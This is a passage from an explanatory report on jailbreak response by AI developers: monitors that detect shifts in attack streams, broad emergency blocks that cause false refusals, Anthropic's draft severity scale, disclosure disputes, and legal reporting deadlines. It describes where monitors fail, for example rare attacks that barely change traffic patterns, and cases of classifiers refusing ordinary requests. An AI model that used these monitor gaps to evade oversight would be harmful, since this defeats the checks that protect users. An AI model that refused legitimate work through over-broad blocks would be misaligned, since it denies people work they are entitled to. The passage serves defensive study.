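A prompt that fits one known kind gets a low score, even if it looks nothing like the other kinds. Taking the minimum therefore keeps the monitor from raising an alarm when attackers switch to another familiar method. With W set to 10, the alarm goes off when the score stays above its threshold for three prompts in a row.

Qian and colleagues tested this on streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to an unfamiliar attack halfway. The monitor detected 45.8% of the switches, and a version that kept evidence from the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams of a single known attack. The better version still missed about a third of the switches after 500 examples of the new attack, which would be ten days of use at 50 attempts a day. Detection depended almost entirely on how much the new attack differed from the nearest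 known one (a correlation of 0.98).

The researchers also added the monitors to two existing filters, including MTK, and the share of successful attacks stopped rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. This figure assumes that stricter review would have stopped every prompt the monitors sent to it. A larger problem is that the streams contained only attacks, whereas a live service would first have to separate attacks from everything else.

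Monitors that watch all traffic avoid that step, but rare attacks are hard for them to detect. In the online shift study, alarms came an average of about 40 requests after traffic changed to mostly harmful prompts. But a jailbreak that appears in one request in 10,000 would barely alter the overall pattern. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on mixed production traffic until the researcher recalibrated the monitor.

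### Hurried fixes refuse more

A fix made from a few examples is likely to be broad, because the developer doesn't yet know which features of the attack matter. When Anthropic retrained its classifier on imitated jailbreaks, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had started to block general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce these false positives, but this takes more time. The classifier that ended the Fable 5 shutdown also raised false positives on ordinary coding.

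A broad fix can still be justified for a short time. Suppose a new jailbreak yields 40 harmful answers a day, and a narrow fix will take three days. A crude block on the whole subject would stop the attack but also refuse 5,000 legitimate requests a day. Over three days, it would prevent 120 harmful answers and cause 15,000 false refusals, or 125 for each harmful answer prevented. If the developer left it in place for two months, it would cause about 300,000 false refusals, about 285,000 of them after the narrow fix could have replaced it. Developers that use emergency blocks should give each one an end date.

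Working quickly also leaves less time for the last stage, checking that the fix holds. A quick test on the reported prompt can't show whether rewordings still work or whether older attacks have started to get through, as they did in Tehabsim and colleagues' patching experiment.

### Grading severity

Developers can't treat every report as an emergency, so they need to decide which jailbreaks to close first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with industry partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

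- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak could be combined with another open one.

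That discretion is necessary because adding scores can mislead. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes might reveal a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, yet it has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four.

In one worked example described in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated level 4. Another example concerns Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have given attackers something new. The same answer today is rated level 0, because every scanner can find the flaw.

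Capability gain therefore decides many disputes. By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass scores zero for capability gain and is only informational. The result depends on who chooses the tasks for the comparison with weaker models, and so far the developer has mostly chosen them.

Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class on the scale, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. A slow assessment would therefore delay the response without breaking the promise. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. It has published no time limits for the lower levels.

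Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft jailbreak scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies used those scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The government has since moved to a method that considers such circumstances. The article's writer, a founding member of a rival scoring project, argues that the jailbreak scale has the same gap, since one technique could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but a disaster in an agent with access to a company's servers. He also wants an independent body to own the scale, because companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models will struggle to convince people.

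### Who can report a jailbreak, and what happens next

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, blames the Fable 5 shutdown partly on the lack of a standing government process. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the severity. Responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access. One of CNAS's four axes, "depth", is missing from Anthropic's scale. It records whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself.

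In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that several companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties require confidentiality with no end date, and that developers grade reports by rubrics nobody else can see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which produced the security leaderboard, and Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had elicited instructions for a chemical weapon. By August 2026, he had received only an automated reply.

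Such a case has no detection or closure date that an outsider could use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that silence may also protect a company in court, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues. They want an independent clearinghouse to take reports, notify every affected company, and publish for each model the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Security researchers have had something similar for software since 1988.

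A fix that takes months is no reason to refuse a report of a jailbreak, since the developer could restrict access or warn other companies in the meantime. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support that reply for variants of known attacks, but Anthropic's range of one day to several months for a fix suggests that Google is right about some other jailbreaks.

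Anthropic has answered part of the criticism. It accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also offers a form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, which weakens the claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere to report their findings. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants can submit reports at any time. Companies also share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members include OpenAI, Google and Meta but not SpaceXAI. None of these arrangements requires companies to publish how long their fixes take.

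### Legal reporting deadlines

The law sets some reporting deadlines, but they are triggered by harm rather than by a jailbreak. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the deadlines run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. The version published in July 2025 allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

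California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The category mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovery.

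Suppose somebody first uses a jailbreak on 1 March, the misuse damages a person's health on 20 March, and the developer learns of its model's role on 1 April. Under the EU code, the first report is due by 16 April, 46 days after the first use. If the jailbreak had caused no known harm, neither deadline would normally apply, however long the jailbreak had worked. Both rules require developers to tell the authorities, but neither sets a deadline for closing the jailbreak.
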